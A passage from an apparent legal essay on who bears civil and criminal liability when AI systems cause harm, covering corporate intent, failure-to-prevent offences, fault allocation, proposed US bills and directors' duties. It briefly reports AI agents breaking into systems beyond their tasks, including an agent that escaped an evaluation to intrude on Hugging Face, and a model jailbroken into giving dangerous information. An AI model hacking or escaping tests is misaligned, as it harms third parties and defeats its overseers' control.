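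Liability for a model's carelessness could also steer developers towards the wrong precaution. Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in computer systems. The developer could train it to refuse requests that look malicious, or could check users' identities and give verified users a model that answers freely. Even if the identity checks worked better, the model that answers freely would look more careless when something went wrong, so the developer would have a reason to prefer refusals.

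Vicarious liability also has gaps. An employer is not normally liable for a wrong that has nothing to do with the job, so if an AI agent sent to buy party supplies defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange, the stranger may have no claim against anyone. The rule does not fit open-weight models either. Ramakrishnan compares a downloaded model to a young man who trains with a charity and later commits a wrong while working for someone else, when nobody would say he was acting for the charity.

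Ramakrishnan concedes that treating an AI system's acts as the developer's own has one advantage. Suppose a shop uses an AI system to detain shoplifters, and the system locks in an innocent customer. Courts generally allow a claim for false imprisonment only if somebody meant to confine the victim, so a developer who was merely careless would owe her nothing. If the system's "intentional" wrongs counted as the developer's, she would have a remedy. Ramakrishnan would rather give her one by widening the developer's duty of care, partly because that approach could also apply to a testing company that had grossly failed to test the system, or to a supplier of bad training data, neither of which employs the system in any sense.

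Ordinary negligence law already works for bodily injury, so the employee model adds little there. Judges would have to change the law to cover fraud, false imprisonment and similar wrongs, whichever approach they took. Ramakrishnan's objections are strong against making companies liable for a machine's carelessness, but much weaker against a rule limited to conduct that would be an intentional wrong if a human did it. Diamantis seems to regard the question as open. His *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023) sets out criteria for a good model of such liability and finds that most available models fail them.

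A wider duty of care gives victims a civil claim, but it does little to help a prosecutor because it does not establish the guilty mind that a crime requires.

### Reading intent from a company's systems

Australia's federal Criminal Code lets prosecutors look for the guilty mind in the organisation itself. They can prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. The provision is about thirty years old, but no court is known to have decided a case on it. One prosecution reached trial, but the judge dismissed it before the jury could consider it. Part of the problem is that "culture" is vague, and it is unclear how a bad culture amounts to a particular intention.

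The law professor Elise Bant proposes a more exact version in *Catching the Corporate Conscience*. She argues that a company's state of mind shows in its systems, policies and practices, a model she calls "systems intentionality". For example, a lender's software might add a fee to every late account and have no step for removing fees charged by mistake. If the lender receives complaints and chooses to go on using the software unchanged, a court could conclude that the lender means to keep the mistaken fees, even if no individual ever decided to.

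Krook would apply this to AI developers. He quotes a 2024 ruling by Australia's highest court, *Productivity Partners*, which said that the acts of automated processes can count as a company's own to the extent that they arise out of a system it has built. He suggests that a developer with weak safety standards and little testing might have a reckless state of mind. However, the ruling requires that senior people who control the company authorised the system. The guilty mind may belong to the organisation, but its controllers must have set up the system, which is close to what a supporter of the composite tool view would say.

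The model works best when harm is regular. A system that cheats customers every month is strong evidence about the company that runs it, but an agent's first break-in is much weaker evidence, because nobody designed the evaluation to produce one. Poor safeguards might show recklessness, but not an intention to enter somebody else's computers. The inference of intention would be far stronger if the company read the incident report and ran the same evaluation again unchanged.

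### Liability without a human wrongdoer

Petrin would go further and no longer require claimants to identify an individual at fault. He says that in Britain and Canada, except in contract and strict liability, a company's liability always derives from a human wrong, so a claim fails if nobody can find one. He proposes that companies instead owe their own duty to use AI safely. A court would consider whether the enterprise as a whole had met an objective standard of care.

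This would help a victim who can see that a company tested badly but cannot find out who was responsible. It would not help if the enterprise as a whole had taken reasonable care, and Petrin rejects general strict liability for AI because the risks vary so much from one use to another. He also expects managers' personal fault to matter less and less, whereas under the composite tool view the enterprise's failure is only the start of an inquiry into who was running it.

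California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, addresses a narrower problem. In civil claims against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm, the defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out Air Canada's argument, but the Act does not make anybody liable. The claimant must still prove her case, and the defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm or that the harm was unforeseeable, which will often be a better defence than the AI's autonomy.

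A much broader proposal appeared online in 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion. It would make whoever deploys a model liable for whatever the model does, as if they had done it themselves. Where an offence requires intent, the court would look for intent in the AI, even if no human had any. The rule would cover crimes as well as civil claims, and would apply even if a company used somebody else's open model. The argument is that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent a harm is fully responsible for it, because that party then spends its money on prevention rather than on paperwork to prove itself blameless.

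Critics mostly accepted civil liability and objected to criminal liability. One argued that if your dog bites a visitor, you should pay for the stitches but not be treated as if you had bitten her on purpose. Treating OpenAI as a deliberate hacker could also expose it to punitive damages far above the harm it had done. Others doubted that a jury would ever accept that software intends things. A practical objection was that anyone deploying an agent would first set up a shell company to take the conviction.

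The dog comparison is the most telling of these. Owners pay for what their animals do because they keep and benefit from them, whether or not the owners had a guilty mind. That reasoning supports strict civil liability but not a criminal conviction. Some critics noticed that under a civil rule, the same model can keep working after the company pays damages, whereas a human employee who broke into another company's systems could lose his job or go to prison, either of which would stop him doing it again.

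### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe would make the company guilty of its own failure, without considering the machine's state of mind. He starts from British law, under which a company commits an offence if it fails to prevent bribery, tax evasion or fraud by someone acting for it. The most recent of these offences, in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, would not cover the debt-collecting agent because it requires a person to have committed fraud. Slabe keeps the failure-to-prevent structure but drops that requirement.

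| | Section 199 | Slabe's offence |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can be guilty?** | A large organisation | A company that developed and deployed the AI system |
| **What must the prosecution prove?** | That a person associated with the organisation committed fraud, intending to benefit it | That the AI system caused or materially contributed to harm above a threshold set by statute |
| **Whose guilty mind is necessary?** | The fraudster's | Nobody's |
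| **What must the company prove to escape?** | That it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud | That it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm |

Deployment would include using a system inside the company, so internal tests would count. The company has to prove its defence because it holds the evidence. Under section 199 it must do so on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that its account is more likely true than not.

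That burden could decide a case. Suppose the evidence leaves a jury thinking there is a 40% chance that a developer's precautions were reasonable. If the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they were unreasonable, the jury would have to acquit. Under Slabe's offence, it would convict, because the developer would not have shown that its precautions were probably reasonable.

Slabe considered allowing companies no defence, but decided that convicting a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express. American courts have also largely limited strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. He believes his version, which allows a defence, would fit American law, and notes that Congress has already made it a crime for a bank to wilfully run an inadequate anti-money-laundering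 programme. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in a case about that kind of failure.

Reversing the burden of proof may cause more trouble in the United States than Slabe allows. The Constitution requires prosecutors to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, although a legislature may make defendants prove a true defence. Slabe describes his proposed offence as in substance one of negligence with the burden reversed. Defence lawyers would quote that description to argue that carelessness is really an element of the crime, which the prosecution must prove.

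The wording also leaves some cases out. A bank that runs an agent on another company's model has deployed the system but not developed it, so it could not be guilty however carelessly it had set the agent up. Slabe's proposed offence also requires actual serious harm, even though he asks how many near misses the public will tolerate. The intrusion that prompted his proposal might not qualify, depending on the threshold for serious harm.

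Slabe does not expect many convictions, since offences like this rarely produce them. British prosecutors have often used the offence of failing to prevent bribery to reach settlements. Rolls-Royce agreed to pay £497 million in 2017 under a settlement that included this charge. Slabe wants the possibility of public examination in court to make companies change their practices.

### Florida's investigation

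Florida is testing existing law with its criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University. A charge of helping the gunman would run into the attribution problem, because in Florida a person who helps with a crime is guilty of it only if he intended the crime to happen. Prosecutors would need to show that somebody at OpenAI intended the shooting, and there is no sign that anyone did. Manslaughter by culpable negligence doesn't require that intent, but it does require much more than ordinary carelessness. Prosecutors would still have to show that people at the company recklessly disregarded a danger to life.

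The state's attorney general seems to want a clearer law. In September 2026 he proposed legislation that would heavily fine technology companies whose chatbots participate in criminal activity, and require them to pay victims and accept monitors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Much depends on what "participate" means. A chatbot that helps a user plan an attack step by step participates in any ordinary sense, but one that tells him when a building is busiest has arguably done no more than a receptionist might. Without a defence like Slabe's, a company could face the same fine whether it had ignored its safety team or taken every precaution anyone could think of.

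### Punishing a tool

Until 1846, if a cart or a horse killed somebody, an English jury could declare it forfeit to the Crown or name a sum for the owner to pay instead. Parliament abolished the practice after juries began to set large sums against railway companies whose locomotives had killed people. The owner bore the penalty, and nobody had to think the locomotive was morally to blame.

Slabe similarly says that a penalty on a company really falls on the investors and officers behind it. If the purpose of corporate punishment is to reach these people, as the company's users, a supporter of the composite tool view can accept it without believing that the company has done wrong.

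Fining a company is not a very accurate way to punish the people responsible. If a court fines a company $1 billion and the chief executive owns 5% of the shares, she bears about $50 million of the loss. Pension funds, employees with shares and other investors bear the remaining $950 million, and most of them had no say in how the company tested its models. Strudler points out that shareholders took on this risk when they invested. That is a fair reason to make them pay for the harm, but it doesn't show that they deserve condemnation, which is what Slabe thinks criminal law adds to damages.

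Some penalties make better sense for a tool than for a wrongdoer. A court order to withdraw a model or rebuild a safety programme under supervision makes sense without blaming the company, just as an inspector can order repairs to a faulty crane without blaming the crane. It is harder to decide whom to condemn. If the blame belongs to the people who cut the tests or ignored the warnings, a verdict against the company alone does not name them. Slabe's trial of the safeguards would at least make the precautions public, and a prosecutor could then ask who had chosen them.

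## Dividing liability among developers, deployers, operators and users

A prosecutor examining a company's precautions may find that another company chose them. The developer trained the pharmacy's chat assistant but did not decide to let it place orders. When several parties contribute to a harm, a court has to decide how much each owes.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent it. Suppose 1,000 pharmacies use the same assistant, which sometimes recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine and so causes $2 million of harm a year. The developer could spend $100,000 on a check that prevents these errors. Each pharmacy could add its own check for $1,000, or $1 million in all. If the pharmacies had to pay for the harm, at about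 $2,000 each, each would buy its own check, and together they would spend ten times as much as the developer would have.

A company needs both knowledge and control to prevent harm cheaply, so a cloud host that cannot tell what a customer's agent is doing is a poor candidate for liability.

### Four causes of harm

| Cause | Who could have known? | Who could have acted? | Who should pay first? |
|---|---|---|---|
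| **A flaw in the model** | The developer, from its tests and from deployers' complaints | The developer, by retraining the model or delaying its release | The developer |
| **A deployer's unsafe configuration** | The deployer, and the developer if many deployers made the same mistake | The deployer, by limiting what the system may do, or the developer, by making the default settings safer | The deployer |
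| **A user's malicious request** | The user, and anyone who monitors the conversations | The user, by not asking, or the developer or deployer, by refusing or closing the account | The user, then any company that ignored clear signs |
| **A failure to stop a running agent** | The operator, from logs and alerts | The operator, or a developer or host that can cut the agent off | The operator |

The last column is only a starting point. A pharmacist would recognise an absurd dose at once, so a pharmacy that saw the error in its transcripts and kept the assistant running should share the cost of the developer's flaw.

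A malicious user can prevent the harm by not making the request. But the threat of damages will not deter someone who has no money or expects never to be caught, so it also matters who could have noticed him. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a security executive told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that a model had guided an attacker into the control network of a water facility, with more than 2,800 attacks on its login credentials. A company that could see thousands of such attempts coming from one account could easily have closed the account.

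When an agent keeps running after it should have stopped, a court can sometimes divide the harm by time. Suppose an agent does $100,000 of damage an hour, and the operator receives an alert after one hour but doesn't act on it for eight more. The first $100,000 may be due to a flaw in the model, but the other $800,000 is due to the operator's inaction. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Senator Josh Hawley made a similar complaint about the Hugging Face incident, calling OpenAI "reckless" both for the test and for its reported failure to limit the damage after it discovered the incident.

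Dividing liability for harm in this way depends on good records, because without them each party can blame the others and the victim may be unable to prove any of them wrong. A House bill would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and to preserve model weights and telemetry for investigators, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

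### "Only a tool"

Calling AI a tool does little to settle who is liable for the harm it causes. A hammer's manufacturer is not liable when a buyer hits somebody with it, but is liable if the head flies off. A developer's argument that AI is only a tool, and that the user alone is therefore to blame, is strongest when the user chose the harm and the system added nothing he could not easily have found elsewhere, and weakest when the system did something he never asked for.

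The Australian fitness class is a case of the second sort, if the allegation is true. The user asked his agent to get him into a class that was full. Most people who made that request would expect the agent to use a lawful method, such as joining a waiting list or checking every few minutes for a cancellation. A user cannot easily predict that an agent will break into the booking system instead, but the developer can test for this by giving the model ordinary tasks that have an unlawful shortcut and measuring how often it takes it.

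The developer should probably bear most of the cost. If a different company built the agent into a service, that company could have made the agent ask for approval before changing anything on someone else's website. The user would deserve a share if he had seen how the agent got the place and kept it anyway. If the booking company left its software badly protected, that could reduce any claim it makes, but not the claim of the customer who lost her spot. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, while the companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. Nobody is likely to sue over the price of one class. If agents did this to a million people, a regulator would have a better chance of stopping it than individual claimants would.

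Air Canada tried the opposite defence in 2024, when it suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Either defence would have let the company running the system pay nothing. The chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the website said the airline did not give such refunds after travel. Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have found that page, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have trusted one part of the website over another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

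The cheapest-preventer principle supports that result. The airline knew its own fare rules and could have checked the chatbot's answers against them once, whereas every passenger would have had to search the website for contradictions. Moffatt had claimed only against the airline, so the tribunal did not have to consider whether a supplier had built a faulty chatbot. If one had, Air Canada could have tried to recover the money from that supplier.

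Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them turned him down, in one case at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, he sued the software supplier rather than the employers, alleging that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that the employers made the decisions and that it only supplied the software.

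In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed much of the case to continue. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, because employers had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to its software. She contrasted this with a spreadsheet, which applies the criteria the employer enters and takes no part in the decision. In 2025 she let the age claims proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide, but neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

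The judge's distinction is a useful test for the tool defence generally, and holding the supplier liable also makes practical sense. An employer with 200 applicants may have too few to show that a screening tool disadvantages people over 40. Workday told the court that its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue, so it was far better placed to detect such a pattern. The employers should still bear some liability, since they chose the tool and could have asked for test results before relying on it.

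Under California's AB 316, defendants cannot blame the AI's autonomy but can still blame one another, so they will argue mainly about percentages.

### Dividing $10 million

Suppose a victim suffers $10 million in harm. A jury finds the developer 50% at fault, the deployer 30% and a user 20%, and the user has no money. Two main rules govern who pays. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any party, which may then recover the others' shares from them.

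| | Share of fault | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | 50% | $5 million | $6.25 million |
| **Deployer** | 30% | $3 million | $3.75 million |
| **User** | 20% | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Victim receives** | | $8 million | $10 million |

Under the second rule, the developer and the deployer cover the user's $2 million between them. If they divide it in proportion to their fault, five to three, the developer pays another $1.25 million and the deployer another $750,000.

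The argument for joint and several liability is that somebody has to bear the missing $2 million, and it should be the two careless companies rather than a victim who did nothing wrong. The rule is hardest to defend when a rich defendant is barely at fault. If a jury found a cloud host 5% responsible and every other defendant were bankrupt, the host would owe all $10 million. Claimants' lawyers would have reason to add a cloud company to every case, and cloud companies would have reason to monitor their customers more closely than most customers would like.

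English law generally makes each wrongdoer liable for all the damage. Australian states let each party owe only its share in most claims for financial loss or property damage caused by carelessness. Many American states have compromised between these rules. In California, each defendant can owe all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only its own share of compensation for pain and distress. Suppose the harm totals $10 million, of which $6 million is economic, and the defendants who can pay are together responsible for 80% of it. The victim would receive the full $6 million and 80% of the remaining $4 million, or $9.2 million altogether.

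Florida largely abolished joint and several liability for negligence in 2006, which could matter to the victims of the shooting at Florida State University. If a jury could assign 90% of the fault to the gunman, OpenAI would owe at most a tenth of the damages. But in 1997 the Florida Supreme Court ruled on a case in which an unknown attacker had shot a shopper in a Wal-Mart car park. It held that the businesses sued over poor security there could not reduce their share of the damages by blaming the attacker, because a careless party should not owe less when the crime it failed to guard against was deliberate. Legislators changed this rule in 2023 for owners and managers of property. OpenAI is not being sued as either, so the 1997 rule may still apply to it.

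### Who pays after the contract

A contract can override any of these divisions of liability. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover another's losses. For example, a developer's standard terms may require a deployer to reimburse the developer for claims arising from the deployer's service.

Suppose the deployer in the example is a small chain of pharmacies with assets of $12 million. Under joint and several liability, it pays $3.75 million. An indemnity clause would require it to reimburse the developer's $6.25 million as well. The chain would then pay the full $10 million and have $2 million left, while the developer, which was half to blame, would pay nothing. If the chain had only $4 million, the clause would bankrupt it and the developer would still have to pay $6 million.

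The clause matters to more than the two companies, even though the victim receives $10 million in all of these cases, because it weakens the incentive that the cheapest-preventer principle is meant to create. The developer could have removed the flaw, and it now knows that its customers will pay if it doesn't.

Large customers can demand a lower price in return for taking on the risk. Some developers have also promised to indemnify business customers against copyright claims, so the cost can fall on the developer instead. A small pharmacy chain that accepts standard terms has little bargaining power, and it can't judge what an indemnity is worth because it can't see how often the model failed in tests.

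Legislators could forbid developers to pass on by contract the share of damages that reflects their own fault. Most American states have a version of this rule for construction, which stops a builder from making a subcontractor pay for the builder's own carelessness. Under such a rule, the pharmacies in the example would owe $3.75 million whatever the contract said.

The U.S. Senate's *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025), better known as the AI LEAD Act, would bar courts from enforcing a term in a developer's contract with a deployer that waives rights or "unreasonably limits liability" for harm the product caused. An indemnity that shifted the developer's whole share of liability to a small deployer looks like such a term, but the bill does not mention such indemnities, so the parties would have to argue over whether the indemnity was unreasonable.

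The same bill would make the deployer pay if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer could then seek reimbursement from the developer, which might work against a solvent company abroad but would recover almost nothing from a bankrupt one. As long as the developer could pay, a court would have to dismiss the case against any deployer that had not modified or misused the system. A pharmacy that carelessly let its assistant order medicines without a pharmacist's approval might therefore owe nothing, even though it could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Where both are at fault, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable" for the portion it caused. This is confusing because joint and several liability normally makes each defendant liable for the whole loss. A court that took "portion" literally would leave the victim in the example with $8 million.

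### What open weights change

A developer that has published a model's weights can no longer fix downloaded copies or monitor their use, so its share of the fault should depend mostly on what it knew when it decided to publish.

Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model and runs it in the cloud, and the agent harms another company. The business is the natural first choice because it selected the model, decided what the agent could do and was operating it at the time. The cloud host should pay a share if someone told it about the attack and it left the agent running. The developer should pay if the published model already had the fault and ordinary tests would have revealed it, but not if the business removed the safeguards.

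A malicious user is harder to deal with, because he may be running the model at home and have no money. The British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about terrorist plots, cyberattacks and biological weapons, as 葉 reports. If someone used such information in a deadly attack, the victims would probably have no one to sue except a developer in another country. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency. Those are good reasons to permit release, but victims would then bear some of the losses from a practice that benefits everyone.

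The AI LEAD Act's rule on absent developers would help in the common case where a company builds a service on a model whose developer is beyond the court's power. If a court had no power over Moonshot, for example, an American company that built a service on Moonshot's Kimi K3 could owe whatever Moonshot would have owed. That would give the company a reason to test the model thoroughly, or to choose one whose developer it could sue.

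### The Hawley and Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026 Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that the existing law is a poor fit because prosecutors have to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into anything.

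The bill sets different standards for the people who run agents and the people who make them. According to 葉, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring civil claims and criminal charges against both. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

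"Operator" seems to include an ordinary user. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) says the plan would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The two accounts differ in what must be proved about the user. A user is reckless if he sees a serious risk and ignores it, which is easier to prove than that he knew what his agent would do. Under either standard, the Australian who wanted a place in a fitness class would probably not be liable unless he had some warning. Both the design and deployment rules could apply to OpenAI for an in-house test like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

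The developer's standard is lower, because "should have known" describes carelessness, and it is also easy to meet. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could claim it didn't know this might happen. Every leading developer now knows that its agents can hack, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

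The offence needs no separate defence, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable even if its agent broke into a system. The wording appears to require the prosecution to prove that the safeguards were inadequate, whereas Slabe's proposed offence requires the company to prove that it took precautions. This is fairer to defendants who face prison, but the prosecution would need evidence held by the developer.

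The division of liability between operator and developer largely follows the cheapest-preventer principle, since each would be liable for what it can control. Its main gap is the deployer that neither trained the model nor typed the request. A company that sells an agent built on someone else's model may count as an operator, a developer or neither, depending on how those terms are defined.

Reports disagreed about whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote the next day that they had announced plans to introduce it. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it since, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current session ends.

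Other proposals focus on civil claims. At the September hearing, LaCasse reports, Paul Ohm suggested letting victims of an agent's cyberattack sue both developers and deployers under the hacking statute, with strict liability for death or serious physical injury. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

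### A shield for developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, which she introduced in June 2025, would make a developer immune from civil claims over its system's errors when a professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, had used the system in serving a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish technical information about the model and the instructions that guide its behaviour, document its known limits and failures, and keep all of this up to date. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. Congress has not passed the bill.

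The bill assumes that the professional is the one who can most easily prevent the error. This is plausible when a lawyer files a brief that cites invented cases, since she can look them up in minutes. It is much less plausible when a doctor buys a diagnostic system to detect tumours that no radiologist could see on a scan, and the system misses one.

Disclosure helps with the first kind of error more than the second. A hospital can avoid using a system on children's scans if it has been warned that the system performs poorly on them, but a doctor who knows that a system misses 3% of tumours still doesn't know which patients to recall. Suppose the developer in the $10 million example had supplied a hospital's diagnostic system and qualified for immunity. In a state where each party owes only its share, the patient could lose the developer's $5 million as well as any share owed by someone who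 could not pay. The bill is attractive because it would reward openness, but legislators could offer a smaller reward, such as protection from punitive damages.

### Companies for AI agents

All these rules assume that a victim can find out whose agent caused the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household AI assistant that offers to speed up the internet connection. It makes 17 copies of itself and consults models from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

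One proposal is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", a legal person that AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. The owners would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the certificate, and anyone harmed by such an action could trace it to the owners.

Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence the agents. An agent needs money and computing power whatever its aims are. If the A-corp had to pay damages, its AI managers would have less of both, so they would have a reason to obey the law and to keep unreliable agents away from the certificate. Companies that chose their agents badly would run out of money and disappear. None of this requires the agents to be conscious or to care about the victims.

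One objection is that an A-corp could shield the people behind it from liability. Suppose an owner puts $50,000 into an A-corp and its agents do $10 million of harm. If the owner has ordinary limited liability, the victim can collect only 0.5% of the damages. The AI managers also have too little incentive to avoid harm, because they too can lose no more than the $50,000. Competition would not reliably remove such a company either, because one with a 1% annual risk of causing a disaster could easily trade profitably for decades before the disaster happened.

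Arbel and colleagues say that owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. But the victim would then have to prove the owner was careless, and an owner who had left everything to the AI manager would argue that he could not reasonably have prevented the harm. The law could rule out that defense by treating the decision to leave the agents unsupervised as careless in itself. It could also deny certification to any A-corp without enough capital or insurance to cover the harm its agents might do.

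A government could require agents to carry identification without giving them companies to run. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill described in Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish standards for securing agents. If a standard linked every agent to a registered person or company, victims would know whom to sue, and that person or company would not be shielded by a new layer of limited liability.

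## Personal liability of directors, officers and owners

Limited liability protects people only as shareholders. Directors and officers can still be liable for what they do themselves, so victims and prosecutors can already take legal action against some of the people who run a company. On the composite tool view, they should be able to do so against anyone who used the company carelessly, which goes well beyond existing law.

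### Officers who take part in a wrong

Under American law, a corporate officer who personally commits, directs or authorises a tort is liable for it alongside the company. A chief executive who orders staff to deceive customers is therefore personally liable, even though the company made the sale.

Most accusations against AI companies concern carelessness, and it is harder to say who took part in carelessness. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a woman in a California housing complex put up outdoor lights after a burglary. The directors of the owners' association ordered her to disconnect them, and an intruder then attacked and robbed her. California's highest court let her sue the directors personally. It held that a director can be liable for failing to act if he knew or should have known that a danger under his control could injure the claimant, and if a prudent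 person with his knowledge would have acted differently.

An AI executive who reads a report that a chatbot is encouraging suicidal users, and leaves the chatbot running unchanged, is in much the same position as those directors. One who never saw the report has a better defence, but a claimant could argue that the executive should have asked for it.

English law protects directors more. In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), a clothing company had infringed a trade mark, which a company can do without knowing it. The UK Supreme Court held that directors who cause their company to commit such a wrong share its liability only if they knew the essential facts that made the act wrongful. An English director would therefore be hard to sue on this basis if the company's model did something nobody expected.

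### Responsible corporate officers

American criminal law goes further for some dangerous products. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. It shipped some that were adulterated or misbranded, which was an offence even if nobody knew about the fault. The jury could not agree on a verdict for the company but convicted Dotterweich. The US Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1943, reasoning that Congress had put the risk on people "standing in responsible relation to a public danger" because the public could not protect itself.

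The Court set out the doctrine more fully in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, and inspectors had found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. To convict an officer like Park, the prosecution must prove that:

1. somebody at the company broke the statute;
2. the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly;
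3. he failed to do so.

An officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. Once he produces some evidence of this, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Park said he had left sanitation to subordinates he trusted. But inspectors had already warned him about similar conditions in Philadelphia, so he had reason to know the arrangement was failing. The Court upheld his conviction and a fine of $250.

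The penalties can now be heavier. Two executives of an egg company responsible for a 2010 salmonella outbreak each received three months in jail, and a federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. Convicting someone who may not have known of the violation is harder to justify when the punishment is jail rather than a small fine.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine is the closest American law comes to the composite tool view, because in United States v. Park a company's president was guilty on account of his authority over its warehouses. But the doctrine applies only to certain statutory offences, mostly concerning food, drugs and pollution, and no comparable offence covers carelessly testing or releasing an AI model.

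A powerlessness defence, if legislators created one, would distinguish between people whom news reports now tend to group together. Suppose an agent escaped from an evaluation because the test computers had internet access. A chief executive who could have ordered staff to disconnect them was not powerless. The head of evaluations might have been powerless if she had asked for an isolated network and her superiors had refused.

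### What directors must oversee

Directors of a large company seldom approve individual tests, so complaints about them usually concern poor oversight. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, has recognised a duty to oversee since the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Petrin describes a breach as hard to prove, because directors are generally liable only if they "utterly" failed to set up controls or "consciously" failed to monitor the company, so a board that honestly runs a mediocre system is not liable.

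The duty has become somewhat stricter for risks that are central to a company's business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), three people died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it, although the company made only ice cream. Delaware's highest court let a shareholder's claim go ahead. The safety of its models is just as central to an AI developer, so a board that never discussed it would risk a similar claim. In 2023 a Delaware court confirmed that officers have oversight duties too.

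The people harmed cannot enforce the directors' duty of oversight, because directors owe it to the company and its shareholders. A shareholder normally has to sue on the company's behalf, and any money goes to the company. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, shareholders brought an oversight claim against Boeing's directors. The claim settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing. The victims' families had to bring their own claims.

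OpenAI's main business is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But in Delaware only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance. They must together hold at least 2% of the shares if the company is unlisted, while $2 million of shares is enough if it is listed. Florida estimated in June 2026 that OpenAI was worth $850 billion, which would make a 2% stake worth $17 billion.

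In Australia, a regulator can enforce directors' duties. Petrin discusses a case that the Australian Securities and Investments Commission brought against company managers. The court accepted that AI could help directors understand long board papers, but said they still had to exercise their own judgement.

Petrin mainly argues that a company's liability to outsiders shapes what its directors must do. Courts have decided almost no cases on directors' duties concerning AI, but boards can learn which dangers to look for from the growing body of rulings on harm to customers and strangers. After the jury verdict against Meta over addictive design, the law professor John Coates asked how the boards of Meta and Alphabet would respond. Under Delaware law, they can't ignore such an obvious warning.

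This argument works well for harms that courts already recognise. It is weaker for other harms, because it makes directors attend to the company's exposure to lawsuits rather than the harm itself. For example, existing tort law would probably have given Hugging Face no remedy for the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, so the threat of a lawsuit gives a board little reason to prevent another one. Directors have also had wide freedom to take lawful business risks. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed an oversight claim against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages, because failing to foresee business losses is not the same as ignoring illegal conduct.

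### When owners lose their protection

Owners of an AI company usually risk only what they invested. This limited liability helps companies raise money and lets people own small stakes in many companies without watching over each one. It also means a share is worth the same whoever holds the others. If any shareholder could owe the company's entire debt, a rich investor would have to worry about whether the other shareholders could pay.

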